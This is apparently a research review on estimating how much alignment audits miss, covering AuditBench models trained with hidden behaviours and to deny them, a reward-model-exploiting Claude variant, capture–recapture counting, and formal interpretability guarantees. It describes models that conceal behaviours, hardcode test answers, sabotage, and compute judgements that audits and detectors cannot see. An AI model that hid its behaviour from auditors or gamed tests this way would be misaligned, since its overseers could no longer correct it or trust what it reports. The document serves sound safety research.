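An intervention can show that one finding is real, but not how much the search missed. Recall is the share of what is present that a search finds. Calculating it requires knowing everything that is present, and nobody knows that for an ordinary language model. The only direct way to measure recall is to plant something known in a model, have auditors who don't know what it is search for it, and count how often they succeed.

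### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built the 56 AuditBench models for this purpose. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattery, appear in almost any conversation, while others, such as a preference for Russia's interests, need the right context, in this case a discussion of policy.

Each behaviour appears in four models, because the researchers combined two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to admit it. They planted it with either 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour, or 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown it. The milder training had the model imitate answers with the admissions edited out. The stronger training, a method called KTO, also penalised the original admissions.

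The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. Each configuration had 896 audits, 16 of every model.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits (%) |
|---|---|
| Text completion, prompts written by a helper model | 58.0 |
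| Writing the user's message, prompts written by a helper model | 53.2 |
| Prefilling, prompts written by a helper model | 51.6 |
| None | 35.5 |
| The same three tools without the helper | 34.5–35.0 |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9 |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3 |

In text completion, the model continues raw text without the usual conversation format. The helper, another copy of Haiku 4.5, writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, runs them and returns the results.

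The same three tools were useless without the helper, mostly because the agent hardly used them. The agent never tried text completion in two thirds of the audits that offered it. When it could prefill the model's answers, it often chose words the model would probably have written anyway. The helper made up for this by trying many different prompts at once. For example, the agent rarely noticed in ordinary chat that one model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. When the helper had the model write users' messages, some of these invented users introduced themselves as Anthropic researchers. The agent then tested how the model treated such users. It succeeded in 15 of 16 audits on one of the two versions with milder training, and in 14 of 16 on the other.

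Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Text completion with the helper succeeded in 86.6% of audits of document-trained models with the milder training against confession, and in 82.6% with KTO. Its overall success rate was 58.0%, which implies an average of about 31% on conversation-trained models. A model trained on documents about PRISM-4 tends to write more of them when it continues raw text, so the tool suits those models unusually well. On conversation-trained models with KTO, the average across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

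### Evidence that didn't help the auditor

The five white-box tools were two kinds of steering, sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and activation oracles. On document-trained models with the milder training, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on the matching conversation-trained models. On the KTO models, the agent did 3.5 to 3.8 points worse with the tools than without them.

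Often the tool had provided good evidence. One model wrote code that passed impossible tests by hardcoding the expected answers, and the sparse autoencoder's features included one for the input and output formats of programming contests. The agent still asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and never checked for hardcoded answers. Seeing that this feature fits the behaviour is easy once someone has named the behaviour, but guessing the behaviour from the feature is much harder.

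A tool can also make the agent miss what it would have found alone. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating those. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them. They found a tendency to defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 for agents using ordinary chat. However, they found a bias about animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60.

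Recall therefore depends on both the tool and the auditor. If a tool finds usable evidence in 80% of audits and the auditor interprets it correctly in half of those, recall is 40%, and a better tool alone can raise it to at most 50%. A more capable auditor might learn much more from the same readings. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the gap between the evidence a tool provides and what an agent learns from it may narrow as agents improve.

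### The model that pleased its graders

Finding the reason behind many behaviours is harder than finding a single behaviour, which is the task in AuditBench. Researchers at Anthropic have repeatedly used one model for this harder test, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to do whatever it believes reward models score highly. Reward models grade a language model's answers during reinforcement learning.

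Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how the model's makers first trained it on text that included invented documents about a supposed Oxford paper on 52 biases shared by all reward models. The biases included the one toward chocolate in recipes and one against telling users to see a doctor. The makers then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it didn't know the earlier research on the audited model. Its report had to establish that that model knew its odd behaviours exploited documented errors in reward models; listing the behaviours wasn't enough. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports with a rubric that two of the researchers had adjusted until the grades matched their verdicts on 22 of the reports.

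In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents without access to the training data succeeded in 12 to 15% of audits when they had a natural language autoencoder, and in under 3% when they didn't, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then found descriptions of this as a known bias of reward models. Nobody had trained the autoencoder on the invented documents, but it started as a copy of the model trained on them.

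When agents could search all the training data, the autoencoder still raised their success rate. They did better, however, when they could search only the pretraining text, where a query for "reward model" led almost immediately to the invented paper. The autoencoder did not help in that case. Agents with all the data assumed that the problem came from later training and looked mostly there.

Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help in any of these conditions. They had features for single biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of a reward model's bias. In an earlier study, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the invented documents and failed with one trained without them. The first autoencoder may have helped mainly by letting the agents search the training data.

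The result also depended on the layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read activations just before the middle of the model, because earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias there. The output of autoencoders trained two thirds of the way up the model often mentioned particular biases but not reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose, so 12 to 15% is probably too high an estimate for a first search at a single layer.

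How much a search has missed also depends on what counts as a finding. The autoencoder helped agents identify the underlying aim but didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they found. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite pattern for an adapter, a small set of added weights that gets a model to describe its own learned behaviour. Over 100 questions, an open replica of the reward-seeking model revealed 16 of the 52 behaviours (31%) with the adapter and 2 without it, but it never stated the aim behind them.

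### Why these figures may not carry over

All of these planted traits change what the model writes, and the researchers had to check this to know that the planting had worked. Surplus computation changes no output, so every tool in the upper half of the AuditBench table would have zero recall for it. Only white-box tools could find it, and the agent couldn't confirm their findings by questioning the model, as it usually did at the end of a successful audit.

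An overseer could try to plant a surplus result directly, for example by training a model so that a linear probe can read the weekday of any date from its activations, while penalising any change in its outputs. But the weekday would then be stored in exactly the form that the probe reads. High recall on such planted results would therefore be weak evidence that a search can find results a model has stored in its own way.

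Traits that arise by themselves affect outputs, but they may still be harder to find than planted ones. Szablewski and colleagues trained new models on the answers of models with planted habits, and made sure the new models showed each habit about as often as the originals. Investigators using activation oracles identified the habit in 16.3% of attempts on the new models, compared with 41.1% on the originals. When the original had learned its habit from pairs of better and worse answers, they identified it in only 5.6% of attempts on the new models. The researchers suggest that planted traits are easy to detect partly because the text used to plant them is stylistically unnatural. The new models were trained only on the originals' ordinary answers, so they don't pick up traces of that style.

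Shenoy and colleagues made a more direct comparison with two AuditBench behaviours. When the behaviour was added to a model the adapter had already been trained on, the model described it in 22 and 26% of its answers for the two behaviours. When the behaviour was in the model from the start, including during the adapter's training, the figures fell to 8 and 10%. Two behaviours are a small sample, but a company auditing its own model is closer to the second situation.

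The bias can also go in the opposite direction, because planting a trait can damage a model. *How to train your model organism* examined 19 of the models from Szablewski and colleagues' suite and found that the logit lens revealed the habit more clearly in those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). A lens might therefore work better on an undamaged commercial model than on a damaged test model. Training also damaged models in AuditBench, where a fault in the data taught many KTO models to continue past the end of their answers and invent a reply from the user. The researchers had to retrain these models and repeat the experiments.

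I would put more weight on the evidence that planted traits are easier, since it comes from comparisons that hold the behaviour fixed.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that an audit caught all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic but not to hide the sabotage. Recall measured on such models may not hold for a model that works against its auditors.

### No positives in 3,000 samples

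Suppose an overseer runs a detector on 3,000 independent samples of a model's ordinary use and it flags none. If it would flag a share p of all such samples, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting the chance to 5% gives the largest rate that is still plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3,000) ≈ 3/3,000 = 0.001

The overseer can be 95% confident that the detector would flag fewer than about 1 in 1,000 samples. The judgement itself may be more common, because the detector can miss cases. If it catches only 20% of real cases, up to about 1 in 200 samples could contain the judgement. The 20% figure has to be estimated from planted cases, so any doubts about those cases also apply to the estimate.

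The samples also have to be independent. If the overseer took 50 tokens from each of 60 conversations, and the judgement lasts through a whole conversation when it occurs, there are effectively only 60 samples and the bound is about 5%. The bound also applies only to the kind of use the samples came from. The model could make a judgement every time it controls a power grid without ever making it in 3,000 ordinary chats.

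*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows how quickly a search that flags nothing loses its value as evidence as the event gets rarer. Kaur measures the strength of this evidence by comparing the result's probability under two possible rates. Zero flags in 3,000 samples are 4.5 times as likely if the rate is 1 in 2,000 as if it is 1 in 1,000, which is moderately good evidence for the lower rate. But they are only 1.16 times as likely if the rate is 1 in 20,000 as if it is 1 in 10,000. For very rare events, a more sensitive detector helps more than any practical number of extra samples.

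### Two searches that overlap

Now suppose that a lens turns up 12 unstated judgements in a model, an activation reader turns up 10, and 6 are on both lists. The reader found 6 of the lens's 12, so it seems to find about half of what is there. If its 10 findings are half of the total, the total is 20:

N ≈ n₁n₂/m = (12 × 10)/6 = 20

The two lists contain 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different judgements, so about 4 are missing from both. This method is called capture–recapture, and people have long used it to count populations that no single list covers.

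With numbers this small, the uncertainty is large. *Hepatitis A surveillance*, which estimates the number of cases of the disease from two sources, uses a version that corrects for small samples:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1 = (13 × 11)/7 − 1 ≈ 19.4

Its 95% interval is

N ± 1.96 × √[(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)(n₁ − m)(n₂ − m) / ((m + 1)²(m + 2))],

which is 19.4 ± 5.8 here. Since 16 judgements are already known, the searches may have missed anything from none to nine.

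Even that range assumes that a judgement found by one method is no more likely to be found by the other. Suppose there are 10 easy judgements and 30 hard ones. The lens finds 8 easy and 4 hard, and the reader finds 7 easy and 3 hard. If their successes are independent within each group, the expected overlap is 10 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 5.6 among the easy judgements and 30 × (4/30) × (3/30) = 0.4 among the hard ones. The totals are again 12 for the lens, 10 for the reader and 6 for both, but there are 40 judgements, and the searches have missed 24 of them.

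This is likely for silent computation, because lenses and activation readers both work from activations and both do best on concepts that have a common name. A review of studies of infectious disease, *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, recommends at least three sources so that researchers can check for such dependence. A third method helps less if it tends to miss the same computations as the first two. The estimate leaves out any result that none of the methods could detect, because that result never appears on any list.

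There is also no warning when the estimate is wrong. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested the method on three incomplete logs of AI agents' actions, where the true number was known. In one simulation, records went missing a fifth more often for actions that one of the logs couldn't capture. The 95% interval then contained the true number in only 18.7% of trials, though it was barely wider than before.

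Theodoro also found that the records have to match exactly. When records were matched by what an action had done instead of by an identifier, the interval contained the true number in 40% of trials in one environment, down from 95%. Audit findings have no identifiers. If one list contains "suspects a test" and the other "finds the scenario artificial", someone has to decide whether these are one finding or two. Counting them as one raises the overlap and lowers the estimated total. False findings raise the estimated total, because two methods seldom produce the same one, so the overseer should remove them before counting.

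I would treat 20 in this example as a reasonable guess at the minimum.

### Seventy percent of the variance

Researchers judge an autoencoder's training by the fraction of variance it explains, but this fraction does not measure recall. Variance measures how much the numbers in an activation change from one text to another, regardless of how much those changes matter. An autoencoder with a score of 0.7 therefore does not necessarily miss 30% of what the model represents.

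Suppose the total variance is 0.5, as in the earlier example, and the model records whether it is being tested along a single direction, moving the activation 0.1 one way if it is and 0.1 the other way if it isn't. If tests and ordinary use are equally common, this shift has a variance of 0.1² = 0.01, or 2% of the total. A reader could miss it and still score as high as 0.98. If a reader scores 0.7, including or omitting the shift would hardly change that score.

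Real networks store equally important features at very different strengths. *Representation biases* (2025) describes a network trained to report two features, one easy to compute and one hard. The last layer used both in the same way, but in the layer before it, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%. In Claude, the word directions that carry unstated steps of reasoning account for at most a tenth of the variation in activations.

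Training a reader for longer doesn't guarantee better recall of a particular concept either. In the reward-seeking model, mentions of reward models generally became more common as the autoencoder's training went on, but they rose sharply about halfway through and then fell back. The researchers don't understand why. An overseer who wants to know whether a reader would report a particular judgement has to test the reader on that judgement.

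### An order of work

These results suggest the following order for an audit. It starts with the steps that must happen before the auditors know anything, and leaves the most resource-intensive readings until there is a reason to take them.

1. Plant several known traits in copies of the model, using different training recipes, and mix in some unaltered copies. The auditors must not know which is which. This has to come first, because nobody can measure how well auditors would have found something they have already heard about. The unaltered copies show how often they report things that aren't there.
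2. Measure how much the model can do without writing. This takes little effort and indicates whether to look for single judgements or longer plans.
3. Search the training data, including the pretraining text. For the reward-seeking model, a search for the right two words was faster than any reading of activations.
4. Question the model with large numbers of varied prompts written by a helper model. Among the tools that Sheshadri and colleagues tested, this had the highest recall, and it needs no access to activations. Any behaviour it reveals can also supply labelled examples for probes.
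5. Compare the model with an earlier version, if there is one. In Szablewski and colleagues' tests, the strongest results generally required such a comparison.
6. Run probes for every suspicion that someone can name, on as much text as possible, and lenses at many layers. Use activation readers, which take far more computation, on the passages that stand out and on a random sample of the rest. Without the random sample, the readers would only ever see what the other methods had picked out, and a count of zero would say nothing about ordinary use.
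7. Have several auditors do all this separately before they compare notes. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent solved the reward-seeking game 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its early ideas. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Separate lists are also necessary for estimating the total from their overlap.
8. Check each lead with a method that didn't produce it, and then intervene on the activations to see whether the model uses the result. Interventions come late because each one needs a specific hypothesis and its own controls.
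9. Reveal the planted traits and calculate recall separately for each kind of trait and each method. Give every negative result with its detector, the layers it read and the source of the samples. After further training, repeat at least the cheaper steps, since the figures apply only to the version that the auditors examined.

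## What guarantees of completeness can be proved

Recall on planted traits is an estimate, and it applies only to traits like the planted ones. A mathematical guarantee would be stronger because it would hold for every result that meets its premises, including results nobody thought to plant. Some such guarantees exist, but those for large models cover only results that someone has named, and the more ambitious ones exist only for small models.

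### The guarantee an overseer would want

The strongest guarantee would come from a procedure that reports every result a model computes. To state this exactly, let x be a prompt, h(x) all the activations the model produces on x, and A a procedure that takes the model and returns a list of functions. A is complete if, for every function f of the prompt,

if some decoder g satisfies g(h(x)) = f(x) for every x, then f is on A's list.

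No useful procedure can meet this condition. An unlimited decoder can compute any function of the prompt from the activations, so the procedure would have to list every function. If prompts were only ten bits long, there would be 1,024 possible prompts and 2¹⁰²⁴ yes-or-no functions, a number with 309 digits. The list would also be the same for every model, so no one could use it to learn anything about a particular model.

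### Limiting the decoder

Usable information, the measure that Xu and colleagues proposed, allows only decoders from a chosen class V. One of their examples is an intercepted message in code. By the ordinary measure, the message contains a great deal of information about the enemy's plans, but a reader without the key can use none of it. For a property Y and an activation h, the definition is

H_V(Y | h) = the lowest average of −log₂ g(h)[Y] that any decoder g in V can reach

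I_V(h → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | h),

where g(h)[Y] is the probability the decoder gives to the true value of Y, and H_V(Y) is the same average for decoders that see no activation. If V contains every possible function, I_V is ordinary mutual information.

Let Y be the parity of three random bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and let V be the set of linear probes that output a probability by logistic regression. With no input, a probe can do no better than predict 50%, so H_V(Y) is 1 bit. The three bits determine Y, so their mutual information with it is also 1 bit. But Y is uncorrelated with each of the bits, so no choice of weights does better than predicting 50% every time, and the usable information is 0. If a layer of the model computes the parity and stores it as a fourth number, the same kind of probe can read it with near certainty, and the usable information rises to 1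 bit.

The list now depends on V. A small neural network can compute parity from the raw bits, so if V included such networks, the layer would add nothing and parity would drop off the list. A linear probe can also perform the last step of a computation itself, which puts a quantity on the list that the model never computed. For two bits a and b, the parity equals a + b − 2ab. If a model holds a, b and their product but never combines them this way, a linear probe still can, so parity goes on the list.

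Even with linear probes, the list is infinite, because any weighted sum of two readable numbers is also readable. The guarantee therefore has to limit what it reports as well as how it reads. A version that an overseer can actually meet is:

for every property f in a stated collection F, the procedure reports f if I_V(h → f) exceeds I_V(x → f) by at least τ bits, on prompts drawn from a stated source.

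To meet this standard, the overseer trains two probes for each property in F, one on the activations and one on the raw prompt, using many more labelled examples than the activation has dimensions, and compares them on fresh examples. This works on the largest open models. It also covers surplus computation, because usable information doesn't depend on whether later layers use the result. However, someone has to write F and label the examples, and a model's guess about a writer's age is covered only if "the writer's age" is in F.

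### Why covering every prompt is hard

The guarantee above holds for prompts like the sampled ones. An overseer worried about rare triggers would want it to hold for all prompts, but proving that is intractable in the worst case.

The reason is that a neural network can contain any logical circuit. Let each value be 0 or 1, and let a unit output max(0, s), where s is its input. Then 1 − a is NOT a, and max(0, a + b − 1) is a AND b, and any circuit can be built from these two. Now suppose that a translation model works out a bit w, which is 1 if a letter's date was a Saturday. Elsewhere, a circuit C reads the rest of the letter and outputs 0 or 1. The only path from w to the translation is the unit

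max(0, w + C(x) − 1).

The weekday is surplus exactly when C outputs 0 for every possible letter. So anyone who could always tell whether a result is surplus could also tell whether an arbitrary circuit ever outputs 1. This is the circuit satisfiability problem, which no algorithm can solve in polynomial time for every circuit unless P = NP.

This argument concerns the worst case. Training isn't designed to make networks hard to analyse, so the networks people actually train may be much easier. But the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* acknowledges that cryptographic results suggest someone could deliberately build a model with hidden behaviour that no efficient test would find.

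### Certificates around a single input

One way to avoid the worst case is to prove a guarantee for only a small region of inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, certify that a chosen subset of a network's parts gives nearly the same output as the whole network throughout that region. They run the subset and the network on the same input and use a standard verification program to bound the difference between their outputs. On image models, the certified subsets continued to match the network closely when the input changed slightly, while subsets that earlier methods had found by sampling could stop matching it.

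*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for attention. For example, it proves that the tokens receiving the most attention stay the same when the input changes slightly. Such a region is less useful for text than for images because tokens are discrete. A small region around one token's vector usually contains no other token, so the certificate may cover no other prompt. *BlockCert* (2025) certifies the language model TinyLlama block by block, and the theorem that combines the certificates is computer-checked. But the error figures used in the theorem were measured on a set of prompts, so the result isn't a proof about all prompts.

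A toy example from Hadad and colleagues exposes a deeper problem for anyone looking for silent computation. A network takes two bits, x₁ and x₂, and has six parts. They hold

x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₁ ⊕ x₂ and x₂ ⊕ x₂,

where ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The output combines all six with ⊕. Equal values cancel, so the output is always x₂. The first part alone reproduces it on every input, which makes that part a perfect explanation of the network's behaviour. Yet the network also holds x₁ in two places, and the explanation doesn't mention it. Erasing one copy of x₁ changes the output, but erasing both doesn't. An overseer who wants to call a result surplus has to erase every copy.

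### Proofs of performance

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 very small transformers, each with a single attention layer, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. For each model, they proved a lower bound on its accuracy over all possible inputs.

Running the model on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs is already a proof. A shorter proof has to use knowledge of how the model works. These models give a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, and then copy what they attend to. Gross and colleagues showed that, for such a model, it is enough to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. Even shorter proofs replace parts of the model with simple approximations and assume that whatever the approximations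 leave out does as much harm as possible.

| Proof | Operations needed | Accuracy proved, average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 99.9 |
| Check sequences of at most three different numbers | 3.4 × 10⁷ | 95.3 |
| Use the full account of the mechanism | 2.1 × 10⁶ | 70.2 |
| The same, without one refinement | 2.1 × 10⁶ | 34.9 |

The refinement concerns quantities that depend on each other. Suppose one term is y and another is −y, with y between 0 and 10. Their sum is always 0, but taking the worst case of each term separately gives 0 and −10, so the bound is −10, which no input can reach. Gross and colleagues narrow this gap by moving the shared variation into one term before taking worst cases, which doubles the accuracy they can prove with the same amount of computation. More generally, proofs of similar length gave tighter bounds when the simplified account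 was closer to what the model does.

Small leftover errors are the main obstacle to doing this for larger models. A proof has to assume that errors from different layers accumulate unless someone can explain why they don't. Suppose each layer can double the error it receives and adds 0.01 of its own. After four layers the bound on the error is 0.15. After 30 layers it is over ten million, even if the real error is tiny.

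People also had to write these proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how, in principle, to derive them automatically from a crosscoder trained on all layers of a model. For a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the bounds are informative within single layers but not for the model as a whole. The paper does reduce one term of the bound, the error from several features interacting at the same neuron, but error still compounds across layers. With a penalty on such interactions, keeping only the largest feature at each neuron in one layer preserved 63% of what the full crosscoder recovers there, up from 10%.

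Even a good accuracy bound doesn't rule out hidden behaviour. A proof of 95.3% accuracy allows the model to do anything on about 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs. A proof about outputs can also omit any result the model computes that never affects those outputs.

Such a proof could, however, confirm that a result found by another method is surplus. If a probe has located the weekday, and a proof shows that no value of the weekday could change the output on any input, then the weekday is surplus on every prompt, not just the ones tested. Given the hardness argument, a short proof may not exist for every model, but it may exist for many.

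### Splitting the weights into parts

A complete inventory of a network's weights would be closer to the original goal. Weight decomposition writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple parts:

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each part multiplies U by the dot product of the activation with V. Δ is what remains of the matrix after subtracting the parts. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 2) and (3, −3) is the sum of two parts, the first with V = (1, 1) and U = (2, 0) and the second with V = (1, −1) and U = (0, 3). For the activation (1, −1), the first part's dot product is 1 − 1 = 0, so it contributes nothing. The second part's dot product is 2, so it contributes (0, 6), which is the whole output. Deleting the first part would therefore not change the output on this input.

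*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) tries to split a network's weights into parts that add up to the original, with each input needing as few parts as possible. It worked on small artificial networks. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to a language model and made the test of which parts an input needs much stricter. A second network gives each part an importance g between 0 and 1 for each token. An adversary can then scale each part by any factor between g and 1, and searches for the combination that changes the output most. Training pushes the output to stay the same under this scaling. This test rules out a decomposition that merely memorises one part per input. In the example with x₁ and x₂, it would count both copies of x₁ as needed, because deleting only one of them changes the output.

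The model has four layers and 67 million parameters. The decomposition found about 10,000 active parts, and the model needs an average of 205 of them per token. Many have a recognisable function, such as responding to an open bracket. Δ takes up any remainder, so the sum is exact, and in that sense nothing is missing from the decomposed matrices. But the decomposition leaves out the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and back, which hold more than half of the parameters.

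The claim that an input needs only its important parts holds less well. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the parts with some importance, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. After 20 steps of the adversary's search, the KL divergence between the new and original predictions (0 if they are identical) was 0.83. After 320 steps it was 40.2, so some combinations of supposedly unneeded parts matter a great deal. They think full robustness may be the wrong target, since an adversary can add up harmless noise from thousands of idle parts, but they expect to improve substantially on these results.

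A model's parts can also be hard to understand even after they are found. Explaining why the model closes the bracket after "< u" required a graph of 162 parts. The graph records how strongly each part influences others, but it can't reproduce the computation without the original model.

The main difficulty with surplus computation is that importance is defined by effect on the output, so a part that works out the weekday but never affects any output has an importance of zero. Training does not reward giving that computation its own part, and it may end up in Δ. An overseer could check which activations Δ responds to, but Δ has no labels and no simple structure. The method would also have trouble separating circuits that the model uses on every token, according to a comment under *[Linkpost] Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. A judgement that is always present, such as a belief about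 who the model is talking to, could easily involve one of those circuits.

The four-layer model was still the largest with a full decomposition in July 2026, according to *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026). Vigouroux and Sharkey decompose only the mechanisms the model uses on a chosen set of inputs, and leave everything else in Δ. Decomposing the model's handling of CSS, a language for styling web pages, took about 7% of the computing power of the full decomposition.

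The targeted method also let researchers analyse a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters outside the token matrices, where they looked for the parts that complete "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". After they swapped the output directions in two pairs of parts, the model wrote "pd" for numpy and "np" for pandas, and almost nothing else changed, which is strong evidence that the parts are real. But the method is incomplete by design. It may even miss part of the chosen behaviour, because if a model does the same job in two ways, one of them is enough to reproduce the output.

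### Heuristic explanations

The Alignment Research Center hopes to keep worst cases from compounding by replacing proofs with heuristic arguments, which give a best guess that can be revised when someone points out a reason to. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) describes the basic rule as presuming that two quantities are independent unless there is an argument that they aren't. Suppose a model does something harmful only when two internal conditions both hold, one on 1 in 1,000 prompts and the other on 1 in 500. If the conditions are presumed independent, the estimate is that both hold on 1 in 500,000 prompts. If someone then shows that the same phrase triggers both, the estimate could rise to as much as 1 in 1,000.

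This approach works only if surprising behaviour has reasons that someone can point out. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* states this assumption as a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which map different inputs to different outputs. For a circuit C with 3n input bits and 3n output bits, P(C) is the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

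For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved randomly, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about 1,024 of them should do so. The chance that none does is about e^−1,024, or 10^−445, so a circuit with this property must surely have it for a reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

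The conjecture is that a fast checking program V exists which takes a circuit and a piece of advice π, such that:

- for every circuit with the property P, some π of reasonable length makes V accept;
- for 99% of random circuits, no π makes V accept.

"Reasonable length" means at most polynomial in the size of the circuit. If the 99% were 100%, the statement would be equivalent to NP = coNP, because deciding whether P(C) holds is as hard as showing that a circuit never outputs 1. Most computer scientists think NP = coNP is false.

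The conjecture appears to be still open, although AI systems have settled many other problems in 2026. The Alignment Research Center suspects that the standard axioms of mathematics can't prove the conjecture even if it is true, because they can't rule out that some circuit has the property by luck. A refutation is possible and would count against the whole programme. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) proposes replacing random circuits with random neural networks, which would bring the question closer to language models.

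Proving the conjecture would still leave an overseer far from having a list of the results a model computes but never expresses. A proof would show that a reason exists, but not that anyone can find it, and the centre isn't looking for explanations that people can understand. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who leads the centre again, considers it very likely that good explanations exist but thinks it less likely than not that finding them is tractable. He puts the chance of reaching the centre's most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI at about 10%.

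Surplus computation is a particular problem because the centre wants to explain the surprising fact that a model performs well in training, and that explanation needn't mention results that don't affect performance. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises this objection about scheming. The explanation would have to cover a hidden plan that contributes nothing to performance, without also covering every other irrelevant thing the model does. A researcher who has since returned to the centre replied that it has much clearer answers to most such questions in 2026 than it had in 2025. This objection seems the hardest of them to answer for results that never affect anything.

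### Outputs produced for unusual reasons

An explanation of normal behaviour could also help detect when a model produces its usual output for an unusual reason. In the example of the AI that guards a diamond, the AI normally predicts that the camera will show the diamond because the diamond is there. When the thief's picture is in front of the camera, the prediction is the same but the reason is different. A detector that compares reasons could raise an alarm even if nobody had anticipated the use of a picture. The centre calls this mechanistic anomaly detection.

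Unlike any probe, it would cover unforeseen judgements that change how a model produces an output, but it would not list what the model computes. According to the centre's overview of its research, nobody has yet turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and the work is mostly on hold.

### Estimating rare outputs

The centre's most concrete results are about how often a network does something. Unlike sampling, the centre's methods do not depend on untested inputs resembling tested ones.

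Its overview illustrates the difference with the whole numbers up to 2³⁰. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. If the scores of 1,000 randomly chosen numbers add up to −20, sampling gives an estimate of −20/1,000 = −0.02. The alternative is to assume that the other numbers' scores are unrelated to these and average zero, which gives −20/2³⁰, or about −0.00000002. If that assumption is wrong, the estimate can be badly wrong until someone supplies the missing argument.

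In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start from a known distribution of inputs and work out the distribution of a neural network's activations layer by layer. Suppose a unit receives 3a + 4b, where a and b are independent and follow bell curves with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The sum follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of √(9 + 16) = 5. If the unit replaces negative values with zero, its average output is 5/√(2π), or about 2.0, which can be calculated without running the network on any inputs. Later layers need corrections because their inputs are no longer independent or bell-shaped.

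On random networks 256 units wide with four hidden layers, the method beat sampling by a factor of 10 to 100. The advantage is largest for rare events. Using about as much computing power as 5,695 samples need, the method estimated probabilities near 1 in 570,000 with an error under 30%. That many samples would usually include no such event.

Unlike language models, these networks have random weights and no attention, and their inputs follow a simple formula. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling. The Alignment Research Center, which offers prizes for better methods, says in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that even tiny trained networks are difficult.

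If the approach did extend to trained models, it could detect some surplus computation. An overseer could cut the network off at a middle layer, attach a probe as the new output, and estimate how often the probe would fire. This would work whether or not later layers use the result, and even if the prompts that make the probe fire are too rare to sample. But someone would again have to specify the property first.

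### Limiting instead of finding

An alternative is to restrict what a model can compute silently. A cap on opaque serial depth, the longest chain of steps between readable tokens, applies to every silent result, even in the largest models. However, it doesn't identify any of those results, and the model can still make many short judgements in parallel. The cap also reduces performance if deeper models perform better.

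The two approaches can complement each other. Errors in a proof compound over layers, and the estimates for random networks get worse with depth, so a model with fewer silent steps would be easier to prove things about. It would also be less able to do a long calculation without expressing it.

| Guarantee | What it covers | Assumptions | Largest model reached | Reaches surplus computation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
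| Probes with limited decoders | Every property on a written list | Labelled examples; prompts like the sampled ones | Large open models such as DeepSeek-R1 | Yes, if the property is on the list |
| Certificates around an input | A small region of inputs | A verifier that can handle the network | Image models; TinyLlama with measured errors | No |
| Proofs of performance | Average accuracy over all inputs | A known set of inputs; an accurate account of the mechanism | One attention layer | Could confirm a known case, but not find one |
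| Full weight decomposition | Every matrix decomposed | Unneeded parts can be removed in any combination, which holds only roughly | 4 layers, 67 million parameters | Not reliably |
| Targeted weight decomposition | What chosen inputs need | The chosen inputs show the whole behaviour | 12 layers, 85 million parameters outside the token matrices | No |
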